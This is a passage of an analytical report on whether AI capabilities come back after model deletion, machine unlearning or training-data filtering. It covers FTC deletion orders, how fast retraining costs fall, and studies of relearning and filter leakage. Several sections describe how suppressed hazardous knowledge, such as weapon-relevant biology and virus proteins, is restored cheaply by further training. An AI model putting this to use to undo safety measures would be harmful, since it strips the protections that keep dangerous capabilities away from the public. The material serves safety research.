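All this applies only to models whose weights have not been published. Once a developer has published the weights, deleting its own copy achieves almost nothing, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded them or of the modified versions they made. If Moonshot deleted its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's users would keep using it as before.

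### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement" because it is meant to take away what a company gained by breaking the law. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counts at least nine more such settlements. In most of them, the company had collected data illegally and had to delete both the data and whatever it had trained on them.

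| Case | What the order covered |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data, and any algorithms or equations that came from them even in part |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Some users' photos and face data, and every model developed in any part with biometric data from its app |
| An education technology company, 2023 | Any models or algorithms it had developed with pupils' data |
| Amazon's Ring cameras, 2023 | Data products, including algorithms, from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed |
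| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | Children's data, location data and voice recordings |
| Rite Aid, 2023–24 | Data connected with an AI system it had used unfairly, and any models derived from those data |

CyberScoop also counts a diet app for children among the early cases. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid differs from the other cases because its offence was how it used an AI system obtained from another company. Lee points out that the models Rite Aid had to delete were not necessarily the one that had caused the trouble. Rite Aid also had to ask any third parties that had received the data to delete it, along with anything they had built from it.

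The best evidence on rebuilding comes from Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. It used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. Its January 2021 settlement with the FTC gave it 90 days to delete the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The company had already replaced them by then. Biometric Update quotes it as saying that it closed Ever in August 2020 and the next month released a new face recognition model that used none of the Ever users' data. The company also said it had already deleted the old data and algorithms. The FTC planned to publish a report on its compliance (Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*).

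Paravision therefore seems never to have lost the capability. This relies on the company's own account, which doesn't compare the two models' accuracy. But Paravision evidently found other photographs to train on, as one would expect of a company that had kept its engineers and code. Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, had gone bankrupt before the order against it, so nobody was left to rebuild anything. Little is publicly known about whether the other companies replaced what they deleted.

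The FTC now seems less keen on deletion orders. In 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because of the burden on innovation. The Rytr order did not require deletion, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets the decision as a sign that the agency is changing how it treats AI companies. In March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Law360).

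He spoke on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The order bars OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models it trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether models derived from the deleted ones still exist elsewhere.

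Private litigants and state attorneys general have also begun to ask courts to order deletion, according to Lee. A ruling in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic makes deletion harder to win in copyright cases. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). On that reasoning, a court has little ground for destroying the model, because the infringement was in building the library. A federal appeals court has since ruled against a legal research startup, and copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Deleting the startup's model would change little, because the company is defunct.

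Lee's general objection is that deletion often does little harm to the wrongdoer but hurts other businesses that rely on the model. This objection is stronger when the model is cheaper to rebuild.

### How fast the cost of rebuilding falls

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper for three reasons. Developers find better algorithms and prepare better data, so each model needs less computing power. Chips improve, so each unit of computing power costs less. And a second team can skip the experiments that failed the first time. A simple formula describes the steady part of the decline:

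C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here C₀ is the cost of the original training run, t is the time since then, and h is the halving time, the time it takes the cost to fall by half. Suppose a company spent $100 million training a model and then deleted it, and the halving time is eight months. Two years after the training run, the cost of rebuilding the model would have halved three times, to $12.5 million.

Eight months is close to an influential estimate of 8.4 months, which is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages that estimate with three others and gets a halving time of about nine months, but half the weight is on the cost of running models, not training them.

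Most of the recent estimates for training are faster. They usually give the factor g by which the computing power needed shrinks each year, which makes the halving time 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 tests on a single scale and found a factor of about 6. In 2026 a writer at Epoch AI reviewed the published figures and settled on about 10, which also covers the training that follows the first long run. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how he averaged them.

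Those factors cover only computing power. Chip performance per dollar has also risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last column of the table adds that improvement.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time, months | $100 million run after two years | With cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 9 | $16 million | $7 million |
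| The example above | 2.8 | 8 | $12.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 | $2.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.6 | $1 million | $450,000 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 3 | $390,000 | $180,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 |

Epoch AI's figure is probably the best single guess, since it draws on the others, but it is imprecise. Its 80 per cent range is a factor of 2 to 50 a year, which puts the cost after two years between $40,000 and $25 million before any saving on chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more conservative range of 2 to 6.

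Scher's approach comes closest to the question of rebuilding. It starts from the first model to reach a given score and measures how quickly the least computing power any model has needed to reach that score falls. The results are noisy, with a factor of about 2 at one score level and about 30,000 at another. A critic in the comments thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Yet when Scher asked for a forecast, the same critic predicted that the computing power needed for one high score would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

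These fast rates also depend on having a teacher model, which deletion might remove. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing teacher, makes training seem to need very little computing power because the usual accounts leave out what went into the teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the training budget. If the deleted model was the only one that good, a new team has no such teacher and should expect a slower rate.

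The formula leaves out other costs too. It covers only the computing power for the final run, but leading companies also spend billions of dollars on data, and a team that lost its data would have to buy it again. The formula also omits the money a team saves from the first day, before any halving, by knowing which approaches failed. Where experiments use more computing power than the final run, as at MiniMax and Z.ai, a team that had kept its notes might avoid more than half of the original computing bill.

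### GPT-2 for less than $100

GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld, is a rare case in which someone has measured the whole decline in the cost of matching a model. In 2019 OpenAI trained it on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since written nanochat, a small public program that trains a language model from scratch, and he tracks how much training time it needs to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

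When the program launched in October 2025, this took 12 hours on a rented machine at about $24 an hour, or $288 (Willison, in *nanochat*). By the end of January 2026, it took three hours and cost about $73 (Willison, 2026). In March, a change in training data cut the time to about two hours, or $48.

Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold over seven years to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year, halving roughly every nine months. Improvements in chips, software, algorithms and data all contributed (*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*). He thinks further improvement is possible, so the minimum cost may be lower.

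This decline is much slower than the recent estimates. If the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen tenfold every year since 2019, it would now be less than a cent. Better chips may account for much of the actual fall. If chips had improved by 49 per cent a year throughout, they would have made training 16 times cheaper, and everything else would have cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

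A possible explanation is that large training runs gain more from new methods than small ones do. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that most of the gain over a decade came from two changes that help more as runs get larger. For very small runs, they estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than chips did. Their largest experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the figures for big models are extrapolations.

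A $100 million model is much larger than GPT-2, and the cost of matching it probably falls faster. At GPT-2's measured rate, which already includes cheaper chips, rebuilding the larger model after two years would cost about $16 million. Using Epoch AI's guess and accounting for cheaper chips, it would cost $450,000. The actual cost is likely between the two, and a company that could afford the original could easily afford even the higher figure.

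### A matching score is not the same model

Karpathy's program produces a different model from GPT-2, with a newer design and different training text, that does slightly better on the same tests. Recreating GPT-2 itself would mean starting from the same random weights, feeding in the same text in the same order, and reproducing the original chips' rounding errors. This is practically impossible without complete records, even with faster chips.

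Two models with the same overall score can also be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better at programming than their general scores predicted, and worse on an image-based test. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Someone who wants a particular skill back may therefore need to train a new model to a general score well above the deleted model's, or may recover the skill at a lower score.

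Deletion is thus much better at destroying a particular model than at removing its capabilities. Losing the particular model still hurts researchers. Vale worries that much of the history of AI is disappearing as companies retire models that outsiders could use only online, because nobody can go back and test them. Historians can't learn how a retired model behaved by testing a new one with an equal score.

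### When deletion still buys time

The formula can be turned round to ask when somebody with a budget B could afford to rebuild the model:

t = h × log₂(C₀ / B)

If the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every eight months, a group with $1 million would have to wait about four and a half years to afford to rebuild a $100 million model. With Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 months, the wait would be two years. A company that can pay the full price would be delayed only by the few months that training takes. Rebuilding an old model also takes a shrinking share of such a company's spending. The cost of training the leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so a developer that spent $100 million on a model two years ago may be spending over $1 billion on its newest one, and rebuilding the old model would cost about 1 per cent of that or less.

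Poorer groups would have to wait for the capability to return, but if the weights were closed, they never had the model. For them, deletion adds little to keeping the weights private beyond protection against theft, a leak or a change of mind by the owner. Deleting Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have ruled out all three, but it would also have deprived Anthropic's partners of their head start on repairs. It would not have slowed OpenAI, which matched the model on some tests by June without having its weights.

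Deleting a model should remove a capability for longest when the data and people needed to rebuild it are gone too. A model is hard to replace if its training records are also gone and nobody can collect them again, or if its developers have dispersed. Deletion also has to happen before others have copied the model, distilled it or caught up with it. Clarifai certified the deletion of OkCupid's photos almost twelve years after receiving them. By then, anyone who wanted face recognition could have bought it from another company.

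## Does a capability return after unlearning or data filtering?

Deleting a model to get rid of one dangerous skill also removes everything else it can do. Developers can instead target that skill by applying unlearning to the finished model or by filtering its training data. Both methods matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

After unlearning or data filtering, someone who has the model's weights and the missing data can start retraining it at once. Researchers therefore measure how much training it takes to restore the capability, which is easier than measuring the delay in years.

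### Three ways to unlearn

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted text, and a retain set, which contains text representing everything the model should keep.

The simplest method runs ordinary training backwards. A model's loss is a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next, and training normally lowers it. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Developers usually lower the loss on the retain set at the same time, to protect the model's other abilities. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, give the combined quantity that training then minimises, which in words is:

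−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The number α sets how much weight the other abilities get. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers. In an example from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model retrained without an invented author's biography made up a plausible book title, while a model that had collapsed repeated the word "keen". Gradient ascent favours the repeated word. A model can also guess parts of a text it has never seen, so the highest possible loss is the wrong target. A variant called negative preference optimisation limits how far training pushes the model, though Lu and colleagues think it can still favour gibberish.

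Another method, representation misdirection, disturbs the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from a text before predicting the next word. Training pushes these numbers in a random direction on the forget set and keeps them near their old values on the retain set.

The third method adds distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first make a model unlearn a skill in one of the usual ways, then train a second, randomly initialized model to imitate it. The second model learns what the first can still do, ideally without picking up any of the unlearned skill.

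### Why the model's answers are not enough

Asking a model about a forbidden subject can fail to reveal what it retains after unlearning, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. They trained one small model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Its output suggested that it had completely forgotten Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned much faster.

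A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division. Since the models behaved alike before the test, the difference must have been in their weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that suppressing a capability more strongly does not necessarily remove it better.

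Training a fresh model, as was done for the third model, is a possible remedy, but it takes a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing them by distillation. More damage made relearning slower but meant the repair needed more computing power. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It worked less well on an existing model with about two billion weights, slowing the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowering general test scores by almost 5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used a tiny fraction of the original amount of training data.

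Relearning tests can mislead too. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied small networks trained to stop reporting one attribute of their input. It points out that a rising output does not prove the skill is back, because the network must also distinguish inputs that have the attribute from those that don't. A network that can't do this has the same problem as the small security models that kept reporting a flaw after developers had fixed it.

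### How long a suppressed skill survives

If unlearning first hides a skill, further training may eventually destroy it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They taught small models an invented grammar in which every symbol could be written in several forms, then continued training on sentences that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them in context for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that period, the models relearned rules at three of the grammar's four levels much faster than an untrained model learned them. After the longest training, they kept this advantage only at the top level.

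Suppression and real loss seem to have different causes. Training on the new sentences steadily makes the model less likely to produce the missing forms. It doesn't directly train against understanding them, and that ability wears away through random variation in the weight updates. Steady changes add up in proportion to the number of steps, but random changes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. Doubling the size of each step should therefore halve the time suppression takes and cut the time to real loss to a quarter. The measured curves fit both predictions.

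Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. The model largely stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. If French text returned in this early period, the model recovered French immediately. After about a hundred steps, however, its internal representations of French deteriorated and relearning became much slower.

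Speech models in *Lost but not erased* (2026) had forgotten much more thoroughly. They first learned German and then switched to another language. When they were trained on German again, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14 per cent fewer steps than models that had never been exposed to it, so some trace of the language had survived. Whether a skill is hidden or gone is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how long the later training lasted.

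### Recovery through unrelated training

Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring back a suppressed skill when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it forget ten of those authors, and then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors. The second asked for the names of different authors, in wording like that of the forgotten questions. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, even though its text mentioned forgotten authors by name. Training on the second set restored names after a few updates.

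An earlier benchmark found that training on text about a closely related topic restores the most unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues object that the benchmark's text sets differed in size, so the model trained for longer on some than on others. When they equalised the training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one test, mock-Latin filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as Harry Potter text did.

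They found that rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning greatly reduced this kind of recovery. Choi and colleagues also report less recovery when training adjusts each block of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. Some failures of unlearning may therefore be avoidable results of poor technique. But both papers rely mainly on facts about invented authors, and a fact a model learned in brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than a skill it acquired over its whole training.

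### Skills that a model was never taught

Data filtering should leave less of a skill to recover than unlearning. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its main experiments used chess models, which learned to predict the next move in records of real games. In about 7 per cent of positions, the player to move is in check, meaning their king is under attack and they must deal with the attack at once. Some models were given the complete games with the training signal switched off at those positions, so they read the replies to check but were never trained to predict them.

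They later switched the signal back on and counted the tokens a model needed before it assigned 60 per cent of its probability to legal replies. Starting from the most advanced saved copy in each training run, this took 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the tokens that a model of the same size needed from scratch. Restarting the training took another 50 steps with none of the missing examples, and counting those steps raises the range to 3.1 to 7.5 per cent. The lower range is a better guide to how much data on the skill someone would need, and the higher range is a better guide to how much training they would need in total.

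A partly trained model might learn everything faster. To check this, Marosi and Antal created a control rule that replaced the correct moves with others in a fixed but arbitrary way. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either rule. Models starting from the same saved copies, however, needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the arbitrary rule as the real one. Much of the saving therefore came from what the models had already learned about chess.

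The never-taught models had learned from the rest of the game which replies were good, and mainly lacked the rule that a player can't ignore a check. One of them gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2 per cent for a normally taught model. But when several legal replies existed, its highest-ranked legal reply was the move actually played in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for the normally taught model and 30 per cent by chance. Models trained only on games without a single check did almost as well.

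This is why general progress lowers the relearning cost. As a model gets better at chess as a whole, it learns more of what a good reply to check requires, and less remains for the missing examples to teach. Marosi and Antal express this with a quantity that can be called the surplus, s. They take a normally taught model that is equally good at everything else and measure how far it exceeds the target score. The units are log-odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. In chess, once the normally taught model has reached the target, the fitted relation is roughly:

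relearning cost = 30% × 10^(−1.12 × s)

A model with no surplus needs about 30 per cent of the tokens it would need from scratch. With a surplus of one it needs 2.3 per cent, and with a surplus of two, 0.17 per cent. This percentage fell at a similar rate in models trained on ordinary web text, and about fourfold for each unit of surplus in models that process chemical formulas written as text.

A model's score on the missing skill was almost useless for predicting how much training it would take to relearn that skill. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which of two relearning runs would take less training 53 per cent of the time, while the surplus did so 85 per cent of the time. Showing that a filtered model fails a test of dangerous knowledge therefore gives little indication of how much training it would need to pass.

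### What happens when a filter leaks

Real filters miss things. Marosi and Antal derived a formula for the effect of keeping only a share f of the examples, comparing models that are equally good at everything else:

odds(f) = f × odds(fully taught) + (1 − f) × odds(never taught)

Suppose a model trained on all the examples escapes check 95 per cent of the time (odds of 20 to 1), and one trained on none escapes 50 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 1). If a filter removes 90 per cent of the examples, the formula predicts odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to 1, or 74 per cent, so the filter removes only about half of the improvement. The formula matched the chess models closely, but for most of the other skills it was much less accurate unless the researchers fitted extra parameters to the data.

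A leak also reduces the training needed to restore the skill. Chess models first trained on 3 per cent of the examples later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models trained on none.

### Unlearned and never-taught models compared

Marosi and Antal also took chess models that had learned to answer check and removed the skill, either by unlearning or by continuing to train without examples of it. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as these models to reach the target from the same starting score.

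The difference was even clearer when training resumed with no examples of replies to check. Within 12 steps, models unlearned by gradient ascent again preferred legal escapes to moves that left the king in danger, giving the escapes 81 to 91 per cent of the two options' combined probability. In the never-taught models, that share changed by less than three percentage points. The unlearned models seemed to have kept the skill but fallen out of practice, whereas the never-taught models seemed to have only related skills to build on.

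The gap was smaller for some other skills, such as a rule about closing rings in chemical formulas, where it was 4- to 11-fold. For matching verbs to their subjects in English, never-taught models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much training as unlearned models, so in some cases unlearning held the skill back at least as well as never teaching it. Verb agreement occurs in almost every sentence, so the missing examples may contain little that a model can't learn from other text.

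### The test with seven billion weights

Chess models are tiny, so Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment on web text with models of 7 billion weights. They switched off the training signal wherever the text stated a country's capital, then restarted training with the signal restored from six saved copies in each of two runs. They measured how many tokens a model needed to give the right capital a probability of 20 per cent. From the last three copies, one run needed 15, 11 and 1.8 per cent of the tokens required from scratch, and the other needed 22, 12 and 1.1 per cent. Models restarted from the three earlier copies did not reach 20 per cent in the training they received. From the final copy, a false list that assigned capitals to the wrong countries took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true one, compared with 1.3 times as many from scratch.

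They also filtered out 97 per cent of the text about Rust, a programming language. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered one. When trained on unfiltered text again, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Its ability to write working code also recovered. At first, 18 per cent of its attempts at small Rust tasks compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid programs. After further training equal to 13 per cent of the original amount, 37 per cent compiled, compared with 41 per cent for an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

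The 2.1 per cent figure understates how much Rust the model needed, because 3 per cent of the Rust text had got through the filter. Counting that text, the model had read 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered model by the time it closed half the gap. The Rust result also comes from a single training run.

### How well filters have held

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on medicine, a subject closer to the ones that worry developers. It removed medical material from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When individual medical words and phrases were cut, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

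The choice of filter mattered just as much for relearning. The model trained on data with individual words removed needed 13 times as many tokens to reach normal medical ability as the model unlearned by representation misdirection. That ratio is within the range Marosi and Antal found in chess. The model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model.

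Rathi and Radford also report that larger models lose more from filtering but need a smaller share of their original training to recover. Marosi and Antal's work can explain both of these seemingly conflicting trends. As models improve, one trained on unfiltered text gains a larger lead over a filtered one on the missing skill, because the remaining text cannot fully replace the removed examples. The same general improvement makes those examples more effective when they are added back.

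In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result in favour of filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main training data, with no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the withheld subject, which is about 300 million tokens and more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a method that disturbs internal representations.

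But the filtered models still answered questions about the withheld information well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web for the missing facts.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filter worked, especially on the larger models, but further training on the removed proteins restored average performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every size. The computing time cost less than $80.

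### Why the results conflict

Published figures for how much training a model needs to relearn a skill are hard to compare. Some researchers divide that amount by the training needed to learn the skill from scratch, and others divide it by all of the model's original training.

| Source | What was missing | Training to restore it | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marosi and Antal | Replies to check, never taught | 0.10–0.78%, or 3.1–7.5% with the restart | Learning it from scratch |
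| Marosi and Antal | Capitals, never taught | 1.1–1.8% from the last saved copy | Learning it from scratch |
| *Lost but not erased* | German, learned and then forgotten | About 86% | Learning it for the first time |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, filtered | Under 0.2% | All original training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Virus proteins, filtered | Under 0.5% | All original training |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology, filtered | Resisted 0.055% | All original training |

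The 300 million tokens in the last row are the 0.055 per cent, a much smaller share than the 13 per cent over which Marosi and Antal followed the return of Rust. Marosi and Antal mention this difference when they compare the two results. Maiwald and colleagues describe the 300 million tokens as roughly the amount needed for recovery, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present them as an amount their models withstood.

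Shares can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Rust model closed half of its gap after only 9.4 million tokens, most of which had nothing to do with Rust. The difference more likely arose because the models were missing different kinds of knowledge. Rust resembles other programming languages in the model's training data, and some Rust had leaked through. The biology tests asked for specific facts, and a fact that can't be inferred from other knowledge should behave more like the arbitrary chess rule. Capitals are also specific facts, and they returned with little training, but the sentences naming them had stayed in that model's training text. If this is right, filtering should work best against isolated facts and worst against skills that overlap with useful ones.

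The effect of model size also differed between studies. The share of training needed for recovery fell with size for Rathi and Radford, rose for Maiwald and colleagues, and showed no trend when Marosi and Antal filtered whole subjects out of models with 20 to 300 million weights. Part of the difference may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same number of tokens was a smaller share of the total, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models learned faster at each step but had more to recover, and the second effect was stronger.

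### What small models cannot show

None of these experiments used a model comparable to today's leading models. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Marosi and Antal used 7-billion-weight models, which are large enough to be useful, but trained them on only about 4 billion tokens. That is less than a hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and commercial models are trained on trillions.

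If relearning keeps taking less training as models improve, it should take far less in a leading model than in any of these experiments. This prediction extrapolates very far beyond the models tested, and there is some evidence against it. Marosi and Antal cite earlier work in which longer initial training made models worse after fine-tuning, and other work in which networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks.

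The skills were also simple. Answering a check or naming a capital takes one prediction, whereas a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure takes many steps that all have to work. A model could recover each step easily and still fail at the full task, or it could lack only one step and succeed once it recovers that one. Maiwald and colleagues say that their scores measure how well a model predicts virus proteins, and that there is no accepted way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

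Finally, the researchers always had the missing data ready. That is realistic for virus proteins, most of which are in public databases. If the material is secret, scattered or unwritten, obtaining it could take much longer than training on it, and the number of tokens needed for relearning would be a poor guide to how soon the capability returns.

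## How can the delay be estimated for a new case?

Retraining is only one of the tasks that can hold up a capability's return. Someone may first have to learn that the result is possible, track down secret material or build a factory. An estimate in years is easier to make, and to criticise, if each of these tasks has its own figure:

1. Define the capability and the event that ends the wait. "A rival has an equal model" and "anyone can download an equal model" are different events, and for GPT-3 they were 16 months apart.
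2. List the parts that are missing. Parts that survive take no time to replace.
3. Count the groups that are both able and willing to try. If there are none, the wait has no natural end, as with the F-1 engine.
4. Choose past cases in which the same parts were missing, including cases in which people failed.
5. Estimate how long it will take to learn that the result is possible, to find the method and to obtain the means, then combine the three times.

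Choosing which past cases to use takes the most judgement. Damascus steel and GPT-2 both came back, but the average of their return times would be uninformative about either steel or software. Trying several plausible sets of cases shows how much the estimate depends on the choice.

### When the times add and when they overlap

Military planners face a similar problem when they want to slow another country's weapons programme. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models such a programme as a network of tasks, some of which cannot start until others have finished. The shortest possible completion time is the total time required for the longest chain of dependent tasks.

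Suppose a team needs three years to find a method, five to build a plant and one to get the plant working. If the design of the plant depends on the method, the total is nine years. If the team can build the plant while it looks for the method, the total is six. In that case, secrecy that adds two years to the search causes no delay, because the team would still find the method by the time the plant is built.

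In the model, the project's manager can also respond by paying to speed up some tasks or by switching to another technology, such as a different way of enriching uranium. The delay that matters is the one that remains after this response.

The time spent learning that the result is possible usually adds to the total delay, since few people will pay for a plant until they believe it can work. Overlapping tasks can also take longer than their averages suggest. If two tasks start together, and each has a constant chance of finishing and takes two years on average, finishing both takes three years on average because the team has to wait for the slower one.

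### Several groups searching at once

When several groups look for the same method, the wait ends with the first success. Economists have studied this situation as a patent race, in work that *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to Loury in 1979 and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. In the simplest version, each group succeeds at a constant rate of λ a year, however long it has already been trying. As *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out, the rates of independent groups add up, so n equal groups together have a rate of nλ:

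chance that nobody has succeeded after t years = e^(−nλt)

average wait = 1 / (nλ)

If five groups each have a success rate of 0.1 per year, the first success takes two years on average, while one group alone would take ten. The wait varies widely even when the rates are known exactly. Half the time somebody succeeds within 1.4 years, but one time in twenty it takes more than six.

A rediscovery rate already includes everyone who was looking, because r = 1 − e^(−nλ). The average life of the flaws in the RAND study implied that outsiders found about 13.5 per cent a year, which makes nλ about 0.145. We can't tell from this figure whether ten people were searching or ten thousand. But if the number of equally good searchers doubled, nλ would rise to 0.29 and the yearly rate to about 25 per cent, so a rate measured before many new searchers join will be too low afterwards.

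### What the groups have in common

Groups are rarely independent, and a shared obstacle can matter more than their number. If all five groups must first wait three years for the same machine, the average wait rises from two years to five, and fifty groups would cut it only to 3.2. Chinese AI developers may face such an obstacle. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) points to a related report that American limits on computing power could delay the next models from both Z.ai and Moonshot. If so, counting them as two independent groups would make the estimate too short.

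The groups also face the same problem, and nobody knows in advance how hard it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, with each group succeeding at a rate of 0.19 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.01. The average rate is still 0.1. But five groups would solve the easy problem in about a year and the hard one in 20, so the average wait is ten and a half years instead of two. After five years without a success, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 99 per cent. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to lengthen the estimate, which stays the same under the simplest model.

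Some problems may have no solution within anyone's reach. *Distributional Competition* (2026), a more general model of patent races, allows for the possibility that a breakthrough never comes. Even a small chance of this makes the average wait infinite, so it is safer to forecast the chance that a capability returns by a given date than to forecast the average wait.

### Cases missing from the record

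The rates in these formulas come from past cases, but the surviving record is not representative. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and forget those nobody built. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. When a state gives up a technology, later writers may also assume that it would never have worked. Maas's examples need sorting because they include nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped partly because of the cost.

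Leaks cause a different error, because a capability regained through a leak can be mistaken for one rediscovered independently. If Klaus Fuchs's spying were unknown, the first Soviet bomb would seem to show how fast an unaided team can work. Distillation raises the same doubt about recent AI models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) notes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot produced Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and argues that this counters the claim that Chinese models depend on it. But the defences may have leaked, and Moonshot could have used answers it collected earlier, which weakens the argument.

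Release dates can mislead in either direction, because the leader or the follower may have had the capability in private for months.

The easiest bias to correct comes from leaving out known cases that have not returned. Here is an invented set of five suppressed techniques:

| Technique | Years since suppression, or until return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Returned |
| B | 3 | Returned |
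| C | 5 | Returned |
| D | 6 | Returned |
| E | 24 | Still missing |

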